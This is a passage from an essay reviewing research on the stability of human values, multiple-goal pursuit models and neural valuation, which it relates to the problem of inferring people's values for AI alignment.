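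People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste, since on the divisive questions they took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones (an average of 11 to 14 seconds, compared with 9 to 10). Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, and used these weights to calculate how close each decision was for her. People tended to change their answers more often when the decision was closer (the correlation between stability and the calculated gap between the two patients was 0.43).

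Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, each based on one session of about 60 answers, agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of two different people, each based on several hundred answers, agreed on 73%. The single-session models contain more error because they use fewer answers, so the true gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is probably wider than seven points. Even when the researchers simulated a person who followed one rule perfectly, the session models agreed on only 89% of pairs, so real people fell about nine points short of a perfectly consistent rule-follower.

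*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people over three to five sessions each. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. This range is close to the smaller study's results and to an earlier finding, cited by Boerstler and colleagues, that 8% to 20% of people changed their judgement on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

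With more participants, Keswani and colleagues could look for real changes in how people decide. Models of a person's decisions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (the correlation between time gap and agreement was −0.12). The researchers also divided participants at the median on two measures: how often people changed their answers, and how much the model of their decisions changed between sessions. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changed their relative weights considerably from session to session. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one.

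Keswani and colleagues can't say why people simplified the way they chose. After a few hundred kidney decisions, a person may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired and taking shortcuts. A developer would want a model to follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of fatigue, but both could produce the same sequence of choices.

Interviews give some idea of what the models miss. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about the same kind of kidney decision. Ten used thresholds or gave a feature more weight at some levels than at others. Someone might, for instance, ignore a patient's drinking unless it was heavy. Some simplified the decision by ignoring most of the features, and others gave each patient points. Four people changed an opinion they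 had already given, and six said they were unsure of their judgements.

A linear model gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can't represent a threshold. If a person follows a threshold rule faithfully, some of her answers will look like mistakes under the model. Likewise, if the grant applicant values her early hours of sleep more than later ones, an experimenter looking for a single *w* could get different figures on different nights even though the applicant's values hadn't changed.

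### Consistent trade-offs between lives

The experiments so far make people look less coherent than they can be. In Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 1,745 people considered a war between two countries. The side that is certain to win can bomb civilians to end the war sooner, and each civilian death saves the lives of more than one soldier. Each participant judged 21 versions of the dilemma, with different numbers of soldiers at risk and between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved per civilian. They then judged the same 21 versions again with one detail changed: either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. (Half did the two sets in the opposite order.)

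Most moral dilemmas in psychology allow only extreme answers. In 15 of these 21 dilemmas, participants could also compromise by sacrificing some civilians to save some soldiers, and 71% of participants did so at least once.

Guzmán and colleagues then checked for contradictions using GARP, an axiom of rational choice. Suppose a participant would rather spare 2 million civilians and save 2 million soldiers than spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers. In another version, the first option saves 3 million soldiers instead of 2 million, but she now chooses the second option. No fixed ranking in which more survivors are better can produce both choices. Over 21 versions, such contradictions are hard to avoid by luck. Simulated participants who answered at random produced a median of 61 contradictions, and those who only imitated how participants as a group responded to the numbers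 produced 45. Between 71% and 78% of the real participants, depending on the wording, produced none.

Some of these perfect records were easy to achieve, because a person who always spares every civilian can't contradict herself. But even among people who compromised, 58% to 64% had no contradictions.

The answers also yield an exchange rate, which the values questionnaires could not provide. Guzmán and colleagues fitted this function to the average answers:

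$$v = \alpha^{1/\sigma} c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, α is the weight on civilians, and σ determines how strongly people respond when the trade-off between saving soldiers and sparing civilians changes. When neither group had chosen the war, α was 0.61 and σ was about 2. One civilian was then worth about 1.25 soldiers if equal numbers of each survived, and about 2.5 if four times as many soldiers as civilians survived. At equal numbers, a civilian was worth about 2.1 soldiers if the soldiers had volunteered, and about one if the civilians had supported the war. So even in this orderly case, the exchange rate depends on how many of each group survive and on whether either group consented to the war. The function describes an average respondent, and an individual might weigh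 lives quite differently.

Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds such a function for the situation at hand, uses it to pick the best available option, and then lets it fade. Consistency within a set of 21 answers is compatible with this view, but the test can't show whether the same person would build the same function a month later.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of mental process is responsible. The psychologist Joshua Greene explains moral dilemmas as a clash between emotional alarms and deliberate reasoning. Guzmán and colleagues argued that emotional alarms would rule out compromise if people couldn't weigh them against anything else. Greene replied that his model "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the model can't produce compromises that also obey the axioms of rational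 choice. For alignment, the consistency of people's judgments matters more than which process produced it.

### What people know about their own choices

If people could say how they weigh things, developers could ask them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people often know a good deal about this, although choice blindness suggests that asking is hopeless. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films whose trailers they might have to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared the reports with weights estimated from the choices.

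For the average participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. In the home studies, about half of the participants had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. On average, decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

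Morris and colleagues tested whether people had worked out their weights by looking back over their own choices, as an outsider could. They showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for estimating the participant's weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, with correlations about 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people seem to know something about their own weighing that their choices alone don't reveal, although Morris and colleagues grant that this knowledge might come from memories of earlier decisions rather than introspection.

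People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified their method, such as going by one attribute or counting the attributes on which an option was better. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The usual model, in which a person weighs every attribute by its importance and adds up the results, best described only 40% of participants.

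Part of the conflict with choice blindness arises because the experiments ask people different things. In the home study, a participant is told to pay attention to how she chooses, sees the attributes in a table, and reports on a pattern across 100 choices. A participant holding the wrong photograph has to explain one choice between two faces, and she may never have had a reason she could put into words. *People confabulate with high confidence* proposes a similar way to reconcile the two literatures, in which people make up reasons when the basis for their decision was weak. It remains unclear how much people know about decisions that are important to them but don't come with a table of attributes.

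### Built on the spot, or stable and noisy

These results could mean that people build their preferences while answering, or that they have stable values and express them with some random error, as the Boltzmann model of choice assumes. If the errors are random, they should occur mostly when options are close in value, go in both directions, and average out when the question is repeated. If people build their preferences while answering, how the question is asked should shift their answers in a predictable direction, and repeating it in the same form should produce the same shift.

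The changed answers about kidneys fit random error well. With β set at 1, the Boltzmann formula implies that someone whose values never change will give her usual answer 99% of the time when two options differ by 4.6 units of utility, and 86% of the time when they differ by 1.8. Those percentages are close to what Boerstler and colleagues found for easy and divisive questions respectively. Boltzmann noise also makes answers less stable as questions get harder, so the link between instability and difficulty doesn't favour either reading, although Keswani and colleagues argue that it rules out mere random noise. The slow drift between sessions is harder to explain as random error, but it was small.

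Preference reversal fits the other reading much better. Asking the student a fourth time would probably have produced the same contradiction, because his pricing method caused it. Framing effects also shift answers in a particular direction. Choice blindness is more ambiguous. A defender of stable values can say that people had no real preference between the two faces, but that is harder to say about moral issues on which they had just stated an opinion.

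The idea that people form all their preferences on the spot also fails, because it can't easily explain why people answer the easy kidney questions the same way 99% of the time over two weeks, or why their reports of what mattered match a hundred of their choices. The war dilemma fits either view, since a person could answer consistently from a stored function or from one she had just made.

The most plausible account is that people bring fairly stable priorities to a decision, such as caring about years of life or the size of a home, and work out exactly how much of one they would trade for another when they have to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold much the same view. The evidence for it is indirect. The questions about the bets, the kidney patients and the war were hypothetical or low-stakes for the people answering them, and the longest of the repeated studies ran for about two weeks. A better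 test would follow the same people for a year and ask them repeatedly, in more than one format, what they value and how they would trade one value for another.

If the mixture is right, developers can write down broad priorities with some confidence, but any exchange rate they write down between goals would partly reflect how people were asked for it. Inferring values from choices therefore requires a model of how the question shapes the answer, and a single parameter for random error can't capture that effect. Checking a trained system is easier because the checker can use only cases where people give the same answer on different days and in different formats.

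An assistant could do something similar for one person, by asking the grant applicant to choose between the two plans and also asking how many pages an hour of sleep is worth to her. If both answers favour the eight-page plan, it has fairly good grounds for helping her to cut. If they conflict, it could show her both and let her decide. It shouldn't average them, because that would hide that she has not yet decided.

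## Studies of people pursuing several goals at once

In most choice experiments, people pick one of a few options, but in daily life they more often have to divide an evening or a year among several goals. Psychologists who study this want to know which goal a person works on next and what makes them switch.

Suppose the grant applicant has a young son, and "be a good parent" is near the top of her goal hierarchy. She tries to spend evenings with him for that reason, so she tries to leave work at five. Asking why she leaves at five leads up the hierarchy, and asking how she manages to see him leads down it.

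### Goals and the means to them

She could also be a good parent by working from home on Fridays or by reading to her son at breakfast. Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, calls the means to one goal its "equifinality set". One means can also serve several goals. Leaving at five might protect her health by getting her to bed earlier, but it can harm a third goal, such as finishing a report for her boss. Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002) describe these links in *A theory of goal-systems*, which sets out a cognitive approach to motivation called goal systems theory. The theory treats goals and means as ideas connected in memory, some more strongly than others.

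People seem to judge how well a means serves a goal partly by what else it does. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier findings that a means looks less effective for any one goal when people link it to several. In one experiment, participants listed things they could accomplish in a library, and some also listed two goals they could not accomplish there. Those who did rated going to the library as more useful for the goals it did serve.

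Schumpe and colleagues proposed that harm to another goal has a similar effect. They asked 96 people with tattoos why they had got one, how painful it was, and how well it had achieved their purpose. People who remembered more pain rated the tattoo as more effective (a correlation of 0.42). But people who were pleased with the result might have been more willing to admit the pain, so Schumpe and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 49 students read one of two labels for the same mouthwash. Students who read that it burns expected it to do more harm, and those who expected more harm also expected it to work better.

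If these findings hold up, how much a person likes a means is a poor guide to how much she values the goal behind it. Her liking for the means may also change while the goal matters to her as much as before. *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit* argues that people with several goals in mind look for means that serve them all, so their preferences among means should depend on which other goals are active. If the mother is worried about her health one day, she might take her son swimming instead of baking with him, though she cares about him just as much.

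The goals themselves seem steadier. *Constructive Alignment* summarises research in which people kept their goals but changed the actions they used to reach them when circumstances changed. An assistant that learned "wants evenings with her son" would therefore still be right in the week the mother started working from home, unlike one that learned "leaves at five" from her calendar. But knowing her goal isn't enough to predict how much time she will give it. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* separates the structure of a goal system, meaning how its goals relate to each other, from how limited resources are allocated among them. Goal systems theory is more informative about structure than about allocation.

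### Closing the gap

Control theory explains how a goal leads to action. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and measures again. In the 1970s, William Powers proposed that people work in much the same way. A person compares what she perceives with a standard and acts to reduce the gap, and her action changes what she perceives next.

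Powers connected many such loops in a hierarchy. As *The Take Control Course* explains, the output of each level is the standard for the level below. If the mother notices that she has missed three bedtimes this week, the gap between this and her idea of a good parent sets a new standard, being home every evening. That sets a lower standard, leaving at five, which eventually leads to the movements of packing her bag. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed a version with nine levels. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* finds three sufficient for habits such as exercise: a long-term goal, a short-term goal and an action.

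According to *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control*, the gap between a goal and the present state directs action, rather than the goal itself. A mother may therefore do nothing about her son's health this month because she sees that he is well, even if she cares about it more than anything else. A method that infers values from effort would rank his health below whatever she worked on instead.

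Many of these standards are setpoints, levels a person tries to maintain, so too much is as unwelcome as too little. Her son wants her home in the evening, but not in his room all night. A reward function that gives a point for every hour they spend together would ignore the upper limit. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for a similar view, that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. Heylighen concludes that nobody can write a complete utility function for the real world, because the variables interact in too many ways. Even if that is true, an incomplete function could still be good enough for a narrow task.

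The evidence for hierarchy in general is better than the evidence for Powers's version of it. *The Take Control Course* cites reviews of brain imaging and computer models in which people organise complex movements under more distant goals and the higher elements last longer. Other hierarchical theories predict both findings. Powers's distinctive claim is that each level sets the standard for what the level below should perceive. Computer simulations have used this arrangement, but a successful simulation shows only that people could work this way.

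### A formula for what to do next

A single loop doesn't determine which of two gaps the mother closes first. *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit* (Jeffrey Vancouver, Justin Weinhardt and Aaron Schmidt, 2010) models this choice by combining control theory with an older idea, that motivation depends on how much a person values an outcome and how likely she thinks it is. In the original model, a goal's priority is its importance multiplied by the distance still to go and by the expected chance of success. The person works on whichever goal has the highest priority at that moment, and her progress then changes the priorities.

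This explained a pattern that researchers had found in a scheduling task. Participants made timetables for students at two fictional colleges and mostly worked on the college with the longer queue of students. As the deadline approached, they switched to the college with the shorter queue, which they still had a chance of clearing.

The original model dealt only with goals that share a deadline. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, extended it. Their best version can be written as

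$$E = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-\gamma\,(T_A - T_R)]}, \qquad U = \frac{\kappa\,(T_R/T_A)\,E}{1+\Gamma\, T_A}$$

Here $T_A$ is the time available before the deadline, and $T_R$ is the time required, which grows with the distance to the goal. *E* is the expected chance of success, which is one half when $T_R = T_A$, and γ sets how sharply *E* changes around that point. The ratio $T_R/T_A$ is time pressure, κ is the goal's importance, and Γ sets how steeply the person discounts goals with later deadlines. *U* is the resulting priority.

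Suppose it is five o'clock. The mother's son needs a costume for a school play, which will take her two hours, and he has to try it on before he goes to bed at nine. Her report needs eight more hours and is due at three in the morning. Let γ be 2 and Γ be 1, and let the report count for one and a half times as much as the costume. If she stays at her desk and works on the report, the priorities change like this:

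| Time | Costume: hours required / available | Report: hours required / available | Priority of costume | Priority of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm | 2 / 4 | 8 / 10 | 0.098 | **0.107** |
| 6 pm | 2 / 3 | 7 / 9 | **0.147** | 0.115 |
| 7 pm | 2 / 2 | 6 / 8 | **0.167** | 0.123 |
| 8 pm | 2 / 1 | 5 / 7 | 0.119 | **0.132** |

The model predicts that she will stay at five and leave at six. If a phone call keeps her in the office until eight, the model predicts that she will give up on the costume, because she can no longer finish it in time. Throughout, the report stays one and a half times as important as the costume.

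An assistant that watched her at five might conclude that she puts work before her son, and at six it might conclude the opposite. Knowing the deadlines would help, but several explanations would still fit her choices. If she didn't discount later deadlines, she would stay at five even if the costume and the report mattered equally to her. The assistant would have to see her choose under many combinations of deadline and workload to tell how much each goal matters to her from how much she discounts later deadlines.

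### How well the model fits

Ballard and colleagues tested the model on 178 Australian students playing a farming game. Each student had to grow two crops to 180 centimetres by the end of each crop's growing season, but could water only one crop a week. Watering made a crop grow by 6 centimetres on average. One crop always started at 90 centimetres with 30 weeks to go, while the researchers varied the other crop's deadline, starting height and growth rate.

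In all four experiments, the students generally favoured the crop with the nearer deadline. The original model predicts the reverse, because there a near deadline only makes success less likely. In the first experiment, the preference disappeared when the crop had so far to grow that the students had little chance of reaching the target. In the second, the researchers adjusted growth rates to keep time pressure the same at every deadline. Students still favoured the nearer one, which suggests that they discounted the later one. In the third, the time a crop needed ranged from a quarter of the time available to four times the time available. At short deadlines, students gave most attention to crops under moderate time pressure and less to those that were safe or hopeless, which matches how the costume's priority rises and falls.

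Ballard and colleagues compared four versions of the model. The version with both time pressure and discounting best explained the choices of 123 students (69%), while the original version was best for 15. The combined version also reproduced the overall patterns fairly closely. But the researchers say they did not try every plausible alternative, and they estimated the model's settings from the same choices they used to judge it.

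For alignment, the bigger limitation is that the experiments hardly tested importance. Both crops mattered equally, and the researchers fixed κ instead of estimating it. Other experiments have shown that incentives change people's priorities, but people's responses to a small payment for reaching a target are poor evidence of how a mother weighs her son against her job. The model is good at describing how urgency and hope of success affect a choice between equally important goals. It can also represent the relative importance of sleep and pages, but we can't estimate that importance from these data.

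People also prioritise in ways that don't serve their goals best. In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) had 20 people make 2,556 decisions each in a game with two scores. Every move had an 80% chance of helping the score the player favoured and a 20% chance of helping the other. Each goal was worth three pence, whether players were trying to gain points or avoid losing them. The researchers worked backwards from the last move to calculate which choice would achieve the most goals on average. Compared with those choices, players too often favoured the goal that was going better when they were trying to gain points, and the goal in more trouble when they were trying not to lose them.

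An assistant that copied these choices would copy the bias too. To correct for it, the assistant would need to know that the player wanted to achieve as many goals as possible. The researchers knew this because they had set the payments, but nobody sets payments for a goal like being a good parent, so an assistant couldn't learn what a person wants that way.

Some departures from the best strategy may reflect limited planning. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* cites a study of people dividing effort between two assets. Their choices were best fitted by a model with a planning horizon of about 7.5 turns, although planning 20 turns ahead would have worked better.

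### Three rules for settling a conflict

The multiple-goal pursuit model boils everything down to one number per goal. People may use simpler rules, and which rule they use can change the outcome. Suppose the mother has three job offers:

| Job | Finishes at | Salary | Interest, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5:00 | 42,000 | 5 |
| B | 6:00 | 55,000 | 8 |
| C | 5:30 | 50,000 | 6 |

She could weigh everything by giving a point for each 10,000 of salary and each level of interest, and taking off two points for each hour after five. Job B would then win with 11.5 points, against 10 for C and 9.2 for A.

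She could also put one criterion first and look at the next only to break a tie. If finishing time comes first, she takes job A. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed a rule based on this idea, called take-the-best, for judgements of fact, such as which of two cities is larger.

Or she could rule out any job that fails a threshold. If she has to finish by 5:30 and earn at least 45,000, only job C is left.

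A researcher who assumes that she weighs everything will misread her choice if she follows either of the other two rules. If she takes job A, he can explain it by taking off more than 4.3 points per hour instead of two. He would then predict that a high enough salary could keep her at work until six, which is wrong if finishing time comes first. If she takes job C, no hourly penalty can explain her choice unless he also changes the other weights, because the penalty would have to be below 3.6 for C to beat A and above 5 for C to beat B.

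The evidence suggests that people use all three rules. In the experiments described earlier, many people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, some people judging kidney patients used thresholds, and most participants in the war dilemma were willing to compromise. These studies used different tasks, so they can't show how often people use each rule in general.

The rule people use depends partly on how much time they have to think. When Alister, Ballard and Herbert (2021) gave people little time to decide between goals, most resorted to a simple rule based on deadlines. A developer who collects quick judgements may therefore learn the rules people use in a hurry, even if the same people would weigh more considerations given an hour.

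Some people treat certain values as beyond comparison with money and won't trade them at any price. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred, and he found that proposals to trade them often provoke outrage. He distinguishes these "taboo" trades from "tragic" ones, in which two sacred values conflict and people accept that somebody has to choose. The war dilemma is tragic in this sense, which may be one reason so many participants compromised.

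Heylighen similarly distinguishes absolute values, which require or forbid an option, from relative ones, which only help to rank acceptable options. One of his examples of an absolute value is that parents should always care for their children. But the mother's value of being a good parent seems to include both kinds. She might miss dinner with her son for a day's overtime pay, but she would refuse any sum to give him up. A developer who wrote down "family comes before money" would wrongly conclude that she would turn down the overtime. One who used her overtime pay to infer what an hour with her son is worth to her would make the worse mistake of concluding that she would give him up for enough money.

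People also give up nothing by refusing a trade-off in an interview. They may call a child's safety priceless and still drive him to school on a busy road to save twenty minutes. They might be inconsistent, or they might see taking a small risk as different from selling his safety. An assistant that considered only how people behave, or only what they say they would refuse, would miss part of what they value.

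### New goals and changing rewards

The goals discussed so far were fixed in advance, but people also form goals as they go along. *Constructive Alignment* describes the philosopher John Dewey's argument that goals emerge during action and change as people see the results. It also describes research by Geoffrey Saxe in which people formed goals while working with others and with shared tools. The mother might start the costume only because the school asked for one, then find that she and her son enjoy sewing and decide to make one every year, a goal she couldn't have reported if asked beforehand.

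A current goal can also change what a person finds rewarding. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* explains that, under control theory, narrowing the gap between a person's current state and their goal reinforces the behaviour that narrowed it, much as an external reward would. Finishing a sleeve feels good to the mother while she is making the costume, though a sleeve on its own would be worth nothing to her if she weren't making one.

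Effort is a clearer case, because people usually avoid it. *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* gave people goals that they could reach only by making enough effort before a deadline. The pressure at each moment was the work left divided by the time left, which is close to the ratio in the multiple-goal pursuit model. Under pressure, participants sought out the more effortful option, and across three studies they completed between 62% and 70% of their goals. Someone who saw their choices but didn't know the goal or the deadline might have concluded that they had started to enjoy hard work.

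These results suggest that a researcher using IRL would also need to infer which goal a person has at each moment, and to allow for goals that the person forms while being observed.

### From minutes to years

In the first experiment with the farming game, each student made 1,800 decisions over 50 rounds and saw after each decision how much the crops had grown. With that many choices, researchers can distinguish theories that would look the same over a handful of decisions.

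Ballard, Neal and colleagues (2022), in *A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making*, proposed a broader model in which motivation depends on the distance to a goal, the time left and the rate of progress required. *Modelling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision Making* applied the model outside the laboratory, to two decades of professional basketball, but a game lasts only a few hours and its rules set the goal.

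The findings are less clear over weeks and months. *Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?* followed university students as their exams approached. It suggests that valuing a goal and expecting to succeed may matter differently when people choose the goal than when they work towards it, so neither always goes with more studying. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* notes that many people have abandoned their New Year's resolutions, which they chose freely, by the middle of February. It investigates whether they gave up because they didn't enjoy pursuing them. Someone who abandons a resolution to exercise may therefore still have valued her health.

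Much less is known about how people weigh life goals over years. *The Development and Validation of a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model* (2019) noted that theories of how people pursue goals over time did not yet include how values and identities influence everyday goals. The long-running surveys of values don't record how people divide their time between goals. To learn this, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record their values, deadlines and expectations, and what they gave up.

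Developers can already use the short-term findings to check a trained system. They could give an assistant two versions of the mother's evening that differ only in when the report is due, and see whether it tells her that her priorities have changed. It would be much riskier to use the farming results to advise her about taking a job that keeps her away from home for five years. A student who neglects a crop can do better in the next round, but the mother can't repeat those years, and she may not know for a long time whether she chose well.

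## Brain studies of valuation and of the will to act

Questionnaires, choices and how people divide their time give indirect evidence of what they value. If the brain computed a number for the worth of every option, researchers could in principle measure it and learn directly how many pages an hour of sleep is worth to the grant applicant. Neuroscientists have found a lot of brain activity that rises and falls with how much people want things, but they disagree about whether any of it represents such a number.

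### Learning from surprise

The most influential finding in this field is about how animals learn to expect rewards. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built a learning method around such errors, called temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of the reward still to come from each situation and corrects it at every step:

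$$\delta = r + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}), \qquad V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here *r* is the reward received at that step, δ is the prediction error, and α sets how fast the learner changes its estimates. (The full method also discounts rewards that come later.)

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1. It can't predict when the light will come on. All its estimates start at zero, and α is one half.

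| Trial | Error at light | Error at tone | Error at juice | Value of light afterwards | Value of tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, and the error raises the value of the tone. On the second trial the tone already predicts juice, so its arrival raises the value of the light. After many trials only the light, the earliest sign of juice, is still a surprise. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is −1 at the moment the juice was due.

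Some brain cells behave much like the errors in this table. These neurons use a chemical called dopamine to signal to other neurons. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how, in 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from macaques with the method's predictions. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for one appeared. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a reward the animal fully expected.

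Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. A rat that already knows a tone predicts food learns little about a light that experimenters add to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the added cue.

The basic result has held up across species and recording methods, though not every dopamine neuron behaves this way. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a 2024 study of rats, found that 13 of 44 neurons changed their firing significantly after unexpected rewards, and 7 did so when an expected reward was missing. Each test compared only five early trials with five late ones, so the study probably missed some neurons that did respond.

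Other results don't fit the original theory. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons that respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and experiments in which dopamine supports learning without a reward. Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017), in *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, had already argued that the errors help animals learn much more than how valuable a cue is. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either improve the theory considerably or abandon it.

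Even the original theory doesn't explain where *r* comes from. The table's value of 1 for juice was an assumption. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that the dopamine signal follows a reward's subjective worth rather than its physical size, so something in the brain must already have determined what the reward is worth to the animal. Some alignment theorists use dopamine learning to explain how people come to value things like honesty, but the recordings mostly involve juice and food.

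### The case for a common scale

To choose between a page and an hour of sleep, the applicant has to compare unlike things. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by valuing every option on a single scale, called a common currency.

Some of the best evidence comes from monkeys choosing between different amounts of different juices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, and found some whose firing followed the amount of juice weighted by how much the monkey liked that kind. If a monkey treats one drop of grape juice as worth three drops of apple, such a neuron should respond about equally to both.

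Human imaging studies have linked valuation to a neighbouring region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which rise and fall with brain activity. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher compared such studies and argued that this region represents different rewards on a common scale. In 2013, Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable pooled 206 fMRI studies and found that activity there and in the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, rose with subjective value, both for money and for rewards such as food. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a 2022 review of research on eating, describes a meta-analysis in which several regions responded to rewards in general, but only the ventromedial prefrontal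 cortex responded to each type of reward considered separately.

Correlations can't show that the brain uses these signals to choose. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports a more direct test, in which weak electrical stimulation of monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex shifted their choices in predictable ways. *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, a review from the same university, treats the existence of value signals in single neurons as established and focuses on how the brain compares them.

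Economists don't need the brain to keep a common scale of value. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he knew geometry. An economist can likewise describe people as if they maximised utility, whatever happens in their heads. The question matters more to an AI developer who wants to know whether *w* exists before anyone asks about it. If the brain keeps a common scale, *w* is a fact about the applicant that better methods could measure. Otherwise, *w* may be only a summary of what she chose.

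### The case against it

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that neural recordings do not show that the brain computes economic values, by which they mean numbers that belong to each option in its own right and are comparable across all kinds of goods. They accept that the brain can compute such values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does.

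One problem is that many of the signals change with the alternatives, although a reward's value in a common currency should not. In the experiment usually credited with finding value neurons, by Léon Tremblay and Schultz in 1999, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. We would expect this of neurons that encode which option the monkey prefers.

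Defenders can reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust it to the options at hand. *The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction*, a doctoral thesis, reports that when people alternated between valuing single items and bundles, the brain's value code quickly rescaled to whichever kind they were judging. Hayden and Niv think a code for preferences is the simpler explanation. Either way, researchers can't compare readings of the signal from two different settings unless they know how the brain rescaled it.

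Another problem is that valuable things also attract attention, prompt faster movement and bring particular tastes to mind. A neuron that encodes any of these can be mistaken for one that encodes value. If an experiment uses only three rewards, a neuron that responds to one particular juice may also look like a value neuron, because that juice may happen to be the best of the three. Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises.

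Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a true scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen the combination before. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had run it.

They also explain how an animal could choose well without computing the value of each option. In some reinforcement learning methods, the system learns directly which action to take by strengthening actions that turn out better than expected and weakening those that turn out worse. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The system may end up with action weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, since no lever gives more juice than the third, but its weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

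An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. The researchers then had them choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. People tended to choose the option that could bring a punishment over the one that could only bring rewards. They seem to have learned which options to pick and which to avoid, rather than what each option was worth.

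That result should worry anyone who infers values from behaviour. Suppose the mother from earlier examples spent years in a job where she had to either skip lunch or stay late, and learned to skip lunch. In a new job, she might keep skipping lunch even when she could avoid it by sending her boss a harmless email. An assistant that watched her would conclude that she cares very little about lunch, when she has only carried over a habit that made sense in her old job.

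Evidence about what the orbitofrontal cortex does is also mixed. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* reports that, in a task that separated learning from choosing, value signals in rats helped to update expectations but did not directly determine their choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. These results needn't contradict the stimulation experiment, because monkeys choosing between juices may use the region differently from rats working through a multi-step task.

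Overall, there is good evidence that some brain activity tracks how much a person or animal wants something in a given situation. The evidence is much weaker for a single fixed scale on which everything the applicant cares about has a lasting place.

### Values assembled from parts

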